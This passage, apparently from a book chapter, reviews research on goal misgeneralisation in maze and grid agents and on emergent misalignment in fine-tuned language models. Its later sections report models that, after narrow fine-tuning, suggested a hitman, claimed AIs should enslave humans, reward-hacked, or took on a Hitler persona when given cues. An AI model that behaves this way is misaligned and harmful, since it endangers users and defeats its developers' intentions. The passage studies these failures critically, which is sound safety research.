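Training didn't require such consistency, because no agent had ever had to choose between two rewarded objects. The consistency doesn't show that the agents represent a ranking, since a network in which each colour and shape attracts the agent with a fixed strength would also produce consistent choices.

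Shape usually outweighed colour, the reverse of the earlier maze results. Object size may explain the difference, since Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square, whereas objects in the original mazes often covered one to four pixels. Colour sometimes outweighed shape, however. An agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds, whereas one trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Of all the features, the cross had the most influence and black the least. Black is a special case because the maze walls are also black. A policy of heading for anything black would run into walls and lose reward, so it would never earn as much reward as a policy based on shape.

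Agents retained goals from the first stage of training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

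They trained each agent with a single seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown how much results can vary with the seed alone. A difference between two individual agents may therefore be due to chance. The general patterns are more reliable because they come from averages over many combinations of goals.

### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone, without looking at the network. Their method, called latent policy gradients, uses ten latent variables, which are quantities that a model assumes but nobody observes directly. Each network, by comparison, has 4.8 million parameters.

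1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for the features it has and a 0 for the others.
2. Give the simulated agent a list w of ten latent variables, which all start at the same value.
3. Calculate the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. S is a table of numbers, the same for all agents, that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
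4. Turn values into choices. With one object in the maze, the probability of reaching it is p = e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects, the probability of reaching A first is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
5. Simulate the first training stage by adjusting w in small steps that increase p + τh(p) for the rewarded object. The term h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect.
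6. For a second stage, keep the final w from the first and repeat the adjustment with the new object.

The adjustment stops when the value of the rewarded object reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a value of about 1.43 and a success rate of about 81 per cent. They fitted 57 numbers in total (S, τ and the starting value) to all the agents' choices.

A simplified example shows where the effect of order comes from. In it, all values start at 0. Red and diamond gain value at the same rate, and cross gains it twice as fast. Training continues until the values of the goal's colour and shape add up to 12.

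| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Red diamonds only | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 8 | 4 | 8 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 6 because it is red. Training on red crosses then supplies the remaining 6, adding 2 to red and 4 to cross. If red crosses come first, cross reaches 8 and stays there. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, the agent in the third row would choose the diamond, although it trained on crosses last, and the agent in the fourth row would choose the cross. If the goals were blue diamonds and red crosses, they would share no feature, so the second stage would start from 0 and the order would make no difference.

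Brown and Young measured the model's error on a scale where 0 is perfect and giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.368. The model scored 0.151. A version that used only the last training stage scored much worse, at 0.204, but one that used both stages and ignored their order scored 0.153. Training history therefore matters a great deal, but the order of the stages matters little on average. The average understates the effect of order, because many agents had only one stage or had two goals with nothing in common. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and used it to predict those with two, ignoring the order made a bigger difference, raising the error from 0.185 to 0.202.

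### What a fixed prior cannot explain

The effect of order is small, but it rules out one version of the argument from short models. Suppose that training selects among finished policies with a fixed simplicity prior, and let D₁ and D₂ be the experience from the two stages. The weight of a policy is then

2^−L(policy) × P(D₁ | policy) × P(D₂ | policy),

which stays the same if D₁ and D₂ change places. A learner of this kind would have the same preferences whichever goal came first.

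With a fixed prior, either both training stages count equally or the first doesn't count at all, and the agents match neither case. A defender could argue that only D₂ should count, because nothing penalises the agent for forgetting its first goal, but the first stage clearly affected the agents in the experiments.

A description length that depends on what the network already contains could explain the agents' behaviour better. After training on red diamonds, a network has the machinery for heading towards red things, so it can learn to pursue red crosses with very few additional bits. A cross detector would take more bits and improve performance little. If the same network had started with red crosses, it would have had to build something for crosses when it had nothing to reuse, and what it built would still have been there after the second stage. This explanation is also consistent with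 the measure that Donoway and colleagues use for fine-tuning, which takes the starting parameters into account. It fits the agents' behaviour only roughly, though, because if following red were sufficient, an ideal learner of this kind would add nothing for crosses, and Brown and Young's agents acquired some preference for them.

Such a relative measure is easy to misuse, because for any effect of training order, somebody could say afterwards that the first stage must have made one goal shorter to describe. Brown and Young did not measure description lengths, so their results neither confirm nor refute the idea.

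### Salience, ease of learning and length

The best current predictor of these agents' preferences is salience, meaning how strongly a feature shapes an agent's choices after training. In the fitted model, the cross has a salience of 8.9, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Brown and Young estimated these values from the choices of some agents, and the values also predict the choices of similar agents left out of the fitting. However, they don't explain why a cross influences a network more than a diamond does.

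Some features may dominate because they are easier to learn. If a network learns to recognise crosses faster than diamonds or colours, crosses will account for most of its success before it has learned much else. Brown and Young connect their results to gradient starvation, in which the features a network learns quickly remove the errors from which it would have learned others. This explains why some features dominate and why order matters, since the network has already learned a feature from the first stage when the second begins. It would also explain why the CoinRun agent never learned to notice the coin.

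Description length in an ordinary programming language is a worse predictor of what the agents learn. A test for red can look at the colour of a single pixel, while a test for a cross has to compare many pixels, so the colour test should be the shorter program. The invented figures for red doors relied on the same intuition. Yet agents trained on red crosses mainly followed the shape. Nobody has written the programs for Brown and Young's mazes and compared their lengths, but the result is a reason not to assume that a network will learn whatever looks simple to a programmer.

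If length means prequential code length, as it did for the coloured digits, it is no longer a separate explanation from ease of learning. It would still be useful as a measurement made in advance. Reward has no natural conversion into bits, but a researcher could instead train copies of a first-stage agent to predict the moves of a competent player. In one set of mazes only colour would identify the player's target, and in another only shape would. The number of bits needed to learn each set would be the code length for that feature, and the researcher could compare the two lengths to predict which feature the agent will follow after its second stage of training.

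## A grid agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese

Nobody measured the complexity of either goal for the CoinRun and maze agents, so it remained a guess that the wrong goal was the simpler one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) measured this complexity for an agent that can learn to go to a corner instead of to a piece of cheese. They used the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how precisely training has to set a network's parameters to keep its performance at a given level.

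The agent is a mouse on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. It sees the whole grid, moves one square at a time and earns a reward when it reaches the cheese. Reaching the cheese in T steps earns γ^(T−1), where γ is slightly below 1, so slower routes earn slightly less. The experimenters set a mixing parameter α, the fraction of episodes in which the cheese is on a random square. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner. The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible starting arrangements, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible policy) exactly.

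With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, training typically went through three long plateaus separated by quick transitions. The LLCs below are averages over 25 training runs, and the regrets follow from the rules in the second column.

| Phase | What the agent does | Regret | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 0.51 | 28 |
| 2 | Goes to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.37 | 126 |
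| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 0 | 329 |

At each transition the regret dropped and the LLC jumped. An agent in the second phase gets to the corner efficiently but moves away from any cheese below it or to its right, which fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation. This behaviour doesn't require an internal optimiser, because a few fixed rules about edges, rows and columns would produce it too.

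### How much room for error a policy leaves

A trained network is surrounded by a region of parameter settings whose regret is at most ε higher than its own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the LLC. Each time ε halves, the volume falls by a factor of 2^λ, so training has to supply another λ bits of precision.

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, measured from their best values. If the extra regret is a² + b², the region is a disc with area πε, and λ is 1. If the extra regret is a², so b has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ is 1/2. If the extra regret is a⁴, λ is 1/4, because a can be further from its best value before the regret becomes noticeable. The last two cases both depend only on a but have different values of λ, so the LLC is more than a count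 of the parameters that matter.

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC by letting the parameters drift at random near their trained values and measuring the average rise in regret. They multiplied this rise by 1,000, a constant that also sets how strongly the drifting parameters are pulled towards low regret. An LLC of 329 therefore means that the disturbed agent lost about 0.33 in reward on average, out of a possible 0.86 or so. The LLC is defined in the limit of very small disturbances, and this one is large, so the estimates are rough.

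They may also partly reflect the reward itself, since an agent that earns more reward can lose more when disturbed. Elliott and colleagues tested and rejected the hypothesis that the LLC was just a linear function of the regret, but their test doesn't rule out a curved relation.

### Trading regret against complexity

The theory behind the experiment describes an idealised Bayesian learner. It spreads probability over all parameter settings and, after n episodes, weights each setting by about e^(−n × regret). The probability that ends up around a particular policy depends on the policy's free energy,

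free energy ≈ n × regret + LLC × ln n.

The policy with the lower free energy gets more of the probability. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm, so a simple policy can lead at first and lose to a better one later. The crossover comes where

n / ln n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in regret).

This resembles the crossover for the coloured digits, with regret in place of wasted bits. Suppose the better policy's LLC is higher by 20. If its regret is lower by 0.01, the crossover comes when n / ln n reaches 2,000, at about 19,800 episodes. If its regret is lower by only 0.001, the crossover comes at about 248,500 episodes. If the two policies have the same regret, there is no crossover, and the simpler policy's advantage grows as n²⁰.

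The theory needs a rate for converting reward into bits, and Elliott and colleagues assume one. Following a tradition that treats control as inference, they let a policy's probability fall by a factor of e for each unit of regret. The theory would also work with another rate, but the choice strongly affects when the crossover comes.

At the paper's rate, the crossover between the second and third phases comes at about 4,600 episodes, since the LLCs differ by about 203 and the regrets by 0.37. Every training step used 9,600 episodes, so the idealised learner would have switched to the cheese during the first step. In the run the paper illustrates, the agent was still going to the corner after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million episodes. To delay the switch that long, a unit of regret would have to count several thousand times less, and nobody has an independent reason for choosing that figure.

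Elliott and colleagues claim only that agents should move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret during training, and theirs did. They say the relation between the idealised learner and gradient descent is still an open problem. Their proof also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best average reward from its starting position, which is true if no move has a random outcome but false in most games of chance. For suboptimal policies, such as going to the corner, the result also depends on a mathematical condition that has to be checked separately.

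### Which mixtures keep the agent in the corner

When α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner during training, so going to the corner earns exactly as much reward as going to the cheese. CoinRun has the same kind of tie. After training, the agent goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. When α = 1, nothing in training favours the corner, and the agent learns to find the cheese without first going through a phase of heading for the corner.

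In between, α mostly affects how long the agent takes to reach the cheese phase. Elliott and colleagues trained agents with α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped the corner phase. The largest set of results comes from a follow-up by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, 35.2 per cent of 105 agents had reached the cheese phase by step 5,000, and 91.4 per cent (all but nine) had reached it by the end of training at step 16,270.

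Some of the timings fit the theory and others don't. For agents that did go through the corner phase, Elliott and colleagues found that the step at which it began was close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ).

A higher γ reduces the penalty for delay, so the agent gains less by leaving the first phase. The formula for the crossover therefore predicts a later transition, and the transition did come later. A higher α should make the transition earlier. At γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the difference in regret between the first two phases from about 0.12 to 0.15, but the transition came about 200 steps later.

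Agents may also stay in the corner phase for a reason unrelated to complexity. The training method, REINFORCE, strengthens each move in proportion to the reward that follows it, so an episode that ends without reward changes nothing. An agent that only moves up and left misses the cheese in about 71 per cent of the episodes with a random position, and it learns nothing from them unless it happens to stray and reach the cheese. It could therefore get stuck for a long time even if going to the cheese were the simpler policy.

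An experiment in the follow-up fits this explanation well. When Elliott and colleagues removed about 20 of the 14,520 starting arrangements from training, the share of agents that reached the cheese phase by the end of training fell from 91.4 to 67.0 per cent. In the removed arrangements, the mouse starts on the left or top edge and the cheese lies right next to the corner, on the other edge. Removing the mirror-image arrangements at the opposite corner made no significant difference. Elliott and colleagues chose the 20 or so arrangements because the network's complexity already responded to them in the first phase, and they think these arrangements help the network build what it needs for other positions. But these are also the arrangements in which a mouse that has run into the corner needs only one stray step to reach the cheese.

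The argument from short models depends most on the exact tie at α = 0, where the evidence is weaker. The LLCs of 126 and 329 don't apply there, because in those estimates losing skill at finding cheese elsewhere adds regret, whereas it adds none when the cheese is always in the corner. Elliott and colleagues also estimated LLCs using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. These estimates often jumped or changed slope when the agent began to seek the cheese, but they varied much more within and between runs. The corner policy is plausibly simpler in the tied case, but the measurements don't establish this.

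### A simpler policy than the safe one

Elliott and colleagues draw a conclusion for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Safety guarantees, where they exist, usually assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy that is safe. On the usual view, a policy from earlier in training is a rougher version of the final one, and more training or better optimisation will close the gap. Elliott and colleagues argue that the earlier policy may work in a completely different way, and that the idealised learner will keep it for as long as

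difference in LLC > (n / ln n) × difference in regret.

After a million episodes, n / ln n is about 72,400. If the designers tolerate a regret of at most 0.001, the learner could still prefer a policy just over that limit, provided that policy's LLC is at least 73 lower than the safe policy's.

They suggest that goal misgeneralisation is arguably an example, and they extend the idea to power-seeking. An agent trained on many tasks might do best by recognising each task and acting accordingly. But acquiring resources is useful in many tasks, and one general habit of acquiring them might be simpler than many tailored policies. Nobody has tested this idea, which holds only if the general habit has the lower LLC.

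During training, the grid agents passed through a wrong policy with a lower LLC. Stopping at step 2,000 would have produced an agent that ignores most cheese, but most agents left that policy when training continued. These results support the narrower conclusion that a preference for simple policies would make the wrong goal permanent only if the two goals earned the same reward in training, or so nearly the same that training ended before the crossover.

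### Simple in this sense is not the same as short

The LLC kept changing after the agents' behaviour had settled. In the run the follow-up describes most fully, it was 475 at the start of the cheese phase and then fell, although the policy stayed almost the same. Across ten runs, the rank correlation between the LLC and the training step during this phase was −0.99. The overall size of the weights rose slightly throughout training, so shrinking weights did not cause the fall in the LLC.

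To see what was changing, Elliott and colleagues measured susceptibilities, which are estimates of how much the complexity of one part of the network would change if a particular starting arrangement became more common in training. At the start of the cheese phase, the arrangements formed two clusters, one of those in which going to the corner had already led the mouse to the cheese and one of the rest. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a simple routine left over from the corner phase alongside a more complex new one. As the LLC fell, the clusters moved together, as if the two routines were merging.

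They checked the interpretation by pushing the network's internal activity towards what it would have been with the cheese on the opposite side of the mouse. Turning the agent away from the cheese generally took a harder push in the arrangements that the susceptibilities singled out. But this difference remained after the clusters had merged. It was also larger in agents that had skipped the corner phase, though it should have been smaller in them if a leftover corner routine were the cause. The network clearly keeps reorganising while its behaviour stays the same, but it is uncertain whether any of the old policy survives.

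The falling LLC also shows that simplicity in this sense differs from having a short description. In a given language, the length of a policy's shortest description depends only on the policy, while the LLC depends on the parameter setting that produces it. Many settings produce the same policy, so the LLC can change while the policy stays the same.

The LLC also leaves out fixed costs. If the volume of the region around a policy is 2^−c × ε^λ, it takes

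c + λ log₂(1/ε)

bits to specify a setting inside it. The LLC is only the λ in this expression. Suppose policy A has c = 100 and λ = 5, and policy B has c = 20 and λ = 10. A has the lower LLC, but B takes fewer bits until the tolerance falls below 2^−16, or about 0.000015. A simplicity prior of the kind in the first section would affect only c. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that such constant terms can matter when n is small.

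The two ideas agree more closely in an ordinary statistical model, where every parameter has a separate effect on the predictions. The LLC is then half the number of parameters, and the complexity term reduces to the (1/2) log₂ N bits per parameter that made the true heater graph longer than the wrong one. Neural networks aren't like this, because different parameter settings can give exactly the same function.

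The corner policy isn't obviously shorter than the cheese policy when written in an ordinary programming language. A program for the cheese policy has to compare the mouse's row and column with those of the cheese and step towards it. A program for the corner policy has to move the mouse up or left, keep it in line with the cheese once the two are level, and follow the edge after reaching it. Nobody has compared the lengths of the two programs, but they look similar, whereas the corner policy's LLC is less than 40 per cent of the cheese policy's. The grid results are therefore evidence about a bias towards policies that leave more room for error, but little evidence about program length.

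### Training for the worst case

The grid is a simplified version of one of the mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. That paper's theorem about average reward, mentioned earlier in connection with CoinRun, depends on the share of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward than pursuing the right one. If the agent can earn at most 1 in each level, an agent trained to within ε of the best average reward can still have the wrong goal whenever that share is no greater than ε.

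Minimax-regret training minimises the largest regret an adversary can cause by choosing levels. If the agent comes within ε of the best possible result by this standard, its average reward is within ε of the best on any mixture of those levels, including whatever mixture it meets after training. The proof doesn't depend on which goal is simpler. In free-energy terms, the adversary increases the difference in regret. In the earlier example with an LLC difference of 20, increasing it from 0.001 to 0.1 would move the crossover from about 248,500 episodes to about 1,460.

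Real training can only approximate this. The experiments compared ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels with two existing methods that look for levels with high regret. PLR stores the levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible reward and trains on those. ACCEL also trains on slightly altered copies of the stored levels. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level. One version used the highest reward the agent had earned there, and another used an algorithm that solved the maze exactly, which would rarely be available outside such games.

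With ordinary training, agents went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the wrong goal was the dish, about 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese in the corner maze when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact solutions produced agents that pursued the intended goal in every maze at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

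The other combinations failed when distinguishing levels became too rare, because an adversary that selects from sampled levels can only use a distinguishing level if one has been sampled. In a version of the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with estimated rewards did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels there had many keys and few chests, and the agent rarely earned a high reward in them by chance. Its best result so far was therefore well below what was possible, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary chose the wrong levels.

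Selecting among training levels can't help if none of them has the cheese outside the corner. ACCEL could still prevent the failure in the corner maze when it was allowed to change a level by moving the cheese out of the corner. This approach requires a generator that can produce the distinguishing situation and a reward that is correct in that situation. For example, the designers of the assistant that booked restaurants for Alice would have needed a simulator that could produce a pandemic.

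## Language models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training

Because the cheese was always in the corner during training, the grid agent could earn the same reward by seeking the cheese or the corner. Developers can create a similar ambiguity when they fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. If all the examples concern one subject, none of them shows how the model should answer questions about anything else.

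In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks. It also suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband, and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. Betley, Warncke and colleagues give a longer account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

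Many datasets besides insecure code can make a model broadly harmful. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports harmful answer rates of 26.8 per cent after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 per cent for bad financial advice and 27.3 per cent for bad sports advice. These figures come from 168 questions outside the training subject, with eight answers to each.

### Two explanations of the same examples

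At least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general", fit the programming examples. Both lead to flawed code in every training example, so they differ only on other subjects. In English, the general rule is shorter than "be harmful, but only when the question is about programming". A program that followed the narrow rule would also need an extra test for the subject of the question. As with the coloured shapes, though, a rule that looks short to a programmer may not be short for a network.

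Betley and colleagues showed that the insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect. They kept the same responses but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. In their tests, models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Writing insecure code on request is a case of following instructions, so a model that already follows instructions can fit these examples without learning a rule about harm.

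Emergent misalignment is not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, because the training answers themselves were bad. A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise harmless would have learned exactly what its trainers taught it. Only the spread of harmful behaviour to other subjects resembles the earlier cases. Betley and colleagues draw a further contrast by describing this behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, whereas the agent in CoinRun reliably went to the end of the level. The argument from short models still applies, because it doesn't depend on the model having a goal.

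### Comparing the narrow and the general solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two rules in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They got a narrow solution by adding a penalty during fine-tuning for changing the model's answers on other subjects. A network can therefore represent the narrow rule, but training produced it only when the penalty was added. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to achieve, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters reduces the training loss (the model's average error on the training answers) by a given amount. It is stable if the loss stays low when the parameters are disturbed.

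To see how efficiency could decide between two tied rules, consider a learner that minimises

training loss + c × ‖Δ‖².

Here Δ is the list of changes to the parameters, ‖Δ‖ is its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and c is a constant. If both rules can reach the same loss but the general one needs a smaller norm, this learner will learn the general rule.

The norm can stand in for description length if small changes are more probable in advance than large ones. Suppose the prior for each change is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. At a fixed precision, writing down Δ then takes

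‖Δ‖² / (2σ² ln 2)

bits more than writing down no change at all. With σ = 0.1, a change of norm 1 takes about 72 extra bits and a change of norm 2 about 289.

The norm of a change to a model's parameters doesn't always correspond to the length of its description. Changing one parameter by 1 and changing 10,000 parameters by 0.01 each both give a norm of 1. The first change takes a few dozen bits to write down, but if the signs of the 10,000 small changes follow no pattern, the signs alone take 10,000 bits. Fine-tuning also often trains two small matrices whose product is added to a large one. Doubling every number in the first and halving every number in the second can change their norm, but it leaves the product, and so the model, the same.

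The grid agents give another reason for caution, since their LLC fell while the overall size of their weights rose slightly. In the theory behind those experiments, which *Patterning* (2026) also uses, the LLC determines which solution is favoured when losses are equal. Stability is closer to the LLC than the norm is, because measuring stability or the LLC involves disturbing the parameters. The general solution's greater stability may therefore be better evidence of a simplicity bias than its smaller norm, although neither measures description length in bits.

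Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and, between runs, varied how the size of the training steps rose and fell. None of the resulting models behaved much better on other subjects while fitting the training data at least as well. This is consistent with the claim that ordinary training seldom finds the narrow rule, but the test covered only one dataset and a mild change to the training procedure.

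### Characters that pretraining has already built

A small change may be enough to make a model broadly harmful because the model already contains most of what it needs. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at any time. Trained on part of the text from GPT-4o's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the autoencoder found 2.1 million features.

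Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. They added each one to the activity of the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that made its answers most harmful. Subtracting these features from the activity of the misaligned models made their answers less harmful. In ordinary text, the most influential feature is active when morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others are active on sarcasm.

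On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because it is more likely to give those answers. That character also gives harmful answers on other subjects, so the misalignment spreads.

This explains how pretraining could have made the general rule short to describe. In a language with one word for each of the 2.1 million features, naming the toxic persona takes log₂ 2,100,000, or about 21 bits, plus a few more for its strength. A narrow rule could use the same feature, but it would also need to switch the feature on for programming and off for everything else. The 21 bits are only an illustration, because the list of features was compiled by researchers, and fine-tuning changes more than one feature. Wang and colleagues also mention experiments by Turner, Soligo and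 colleagues (2025) that changed a single weight matrix by adding the product of two lists of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, such a change takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

There is some evidence that the general rule comes from pretraining.

- Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a full answer written by somebody else, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.
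- Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had been through pretraining only. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the later training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant.
- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the relevant features in four openly available models. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in models that had behaved well.

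The persona account is compatible with the comparison of norms and explains it. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, so the norm measures how far a solution is from them, and a malicious character already learned in pretraining would shorten that distance. Researchers could test this explanation by removing malicious characters from the pretraining text. If the general rule still had the smaller norm, something other than personas would have to explain why.

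Neither account requires an internal optimiser. Adding a fixed pattern to GPT-4o's activations was enough to make its answers harmful, and adding a fixed pattern doesn't involve a search for ways to do harm.

### Is there one general solution?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 questions from real chatbot conversations lay from the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If the models had become harmful in general, distance should have mattered much less.

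The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 questions, and for each model they reported the layer of the network with the strongest correlation. For the datasets of bad advice, though not for insecure code, the nearest questions also tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

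Their experiments on format are harder to explain away. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as requests for advice, without changing the content. The rate of misaligned answers fell in every case, by 52.5 per cent on average. They also compared the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted each model's internal activity. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that this direction was nearly the same in models trained on different bad datasets. Li and colleagues found this for medical and financial advice, where the similarity was 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, so those two directions were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

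These results count against the idea that every bad dataset teaches a model the same rule, "be harmful in general". They count less clearly against the persona explanation. Li and colleagues argue that an evil persona should be equally evil everywhere, and they found no consistent relation between distance and harm in models instructed to be evil. But in Olmo, one of the four models compared, the relation was as strong with the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). A model might also adopt a malicious character more readily when a question resembles the training data.

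Zhang and colleagues raise another possibility, that fine-tuning partly erases a model's earlier safety training. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers produced more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones produced some. Forgetting could explain why good answers have this effect, while a rule about harm doesn't. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found strong emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

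### Supplying a reason in the prompt

If a model turns harmful because that is the simplest explanation of its training data, supplying a simpler one should prevent it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added a sentence requesting the unwanted behaviour to every training example, fine-tuned the model as usual and then tested it without the sentence.

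In a simple case, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. The same sentence also worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers were harmless, but training on them without the sentence had also produced emergent misalignment.

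Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the training answers less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the whole model. The two-part code can express this idea with some invented figures. Suppose a general shift towards malice takes 200 bits to describe and saves 10 bits on each insecure answer. The savings then match the 200 bits after 20 examples. If the prompt already tells the model to be malicious, the model gives insecure answers a high probability without the shift, which might then save only 0.02 bits per example. The savings would take 10,000 examples to reach 200 bits, and the dataset has only 6,000.

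Several of their results fit this account. An accurate description of the insecure code worked as well as the sentence about malice, while a similarly worded sentence that mentioned no flaw had no such effect. The inoculated models also continued to write insecure code without the prompt, as one would expect if "be malicious" made harmful intent unsurprising but left the model to learn the particular flaws.

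In another experiment, they first taught a small model that "You are Bob" means answering in Spanish and "You are Alice" means answering in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as a direct instruction, although it had no such effect before the model learned the association. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. Learning an association can therefore make an explanation simpler for the model, but the Alice result shows that it doesn't always.

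### Misalignment that returns with a cue

An inoculated model may have learned to be harmful only under certain conditions. Every training example contained the added sentence, so the data fit either rule: be harmful when this exact sentence is present, or be harmful when there is an instruction of roughly this kind. To test which rule models had learned, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, inoculated GPT-4.1 with the sentence about malice while training it on insecure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model did not.

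The researchers got a more extreme result with a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers to such questions. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most training runs, but when the researchers put the sentence back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates. The results varied widely between runs. With a different inoculation sentence, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

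The same thing happens when developers try to dilute the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, which contradict the rule "be harmful in general". They then asked the models unrelated questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model | Misaligned without the instruction, up to 90% insecure code | With the instruction, 20% insecure code | With the instruction, 90% insecure code |
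|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The helpful conversations fit the narrow rule better than the general one, but the models didn't adopt the narrow rule. They seem to have learned something like "be harmful when the prompt looks like a programming task", which also fits the mixed data. This would explain why the share of insecure code made so little difference to GPT-4o. The conversations contained no harmless answers in the format of the insecure examples, so adding more conversations provided no direct evidence against the conditional rule.

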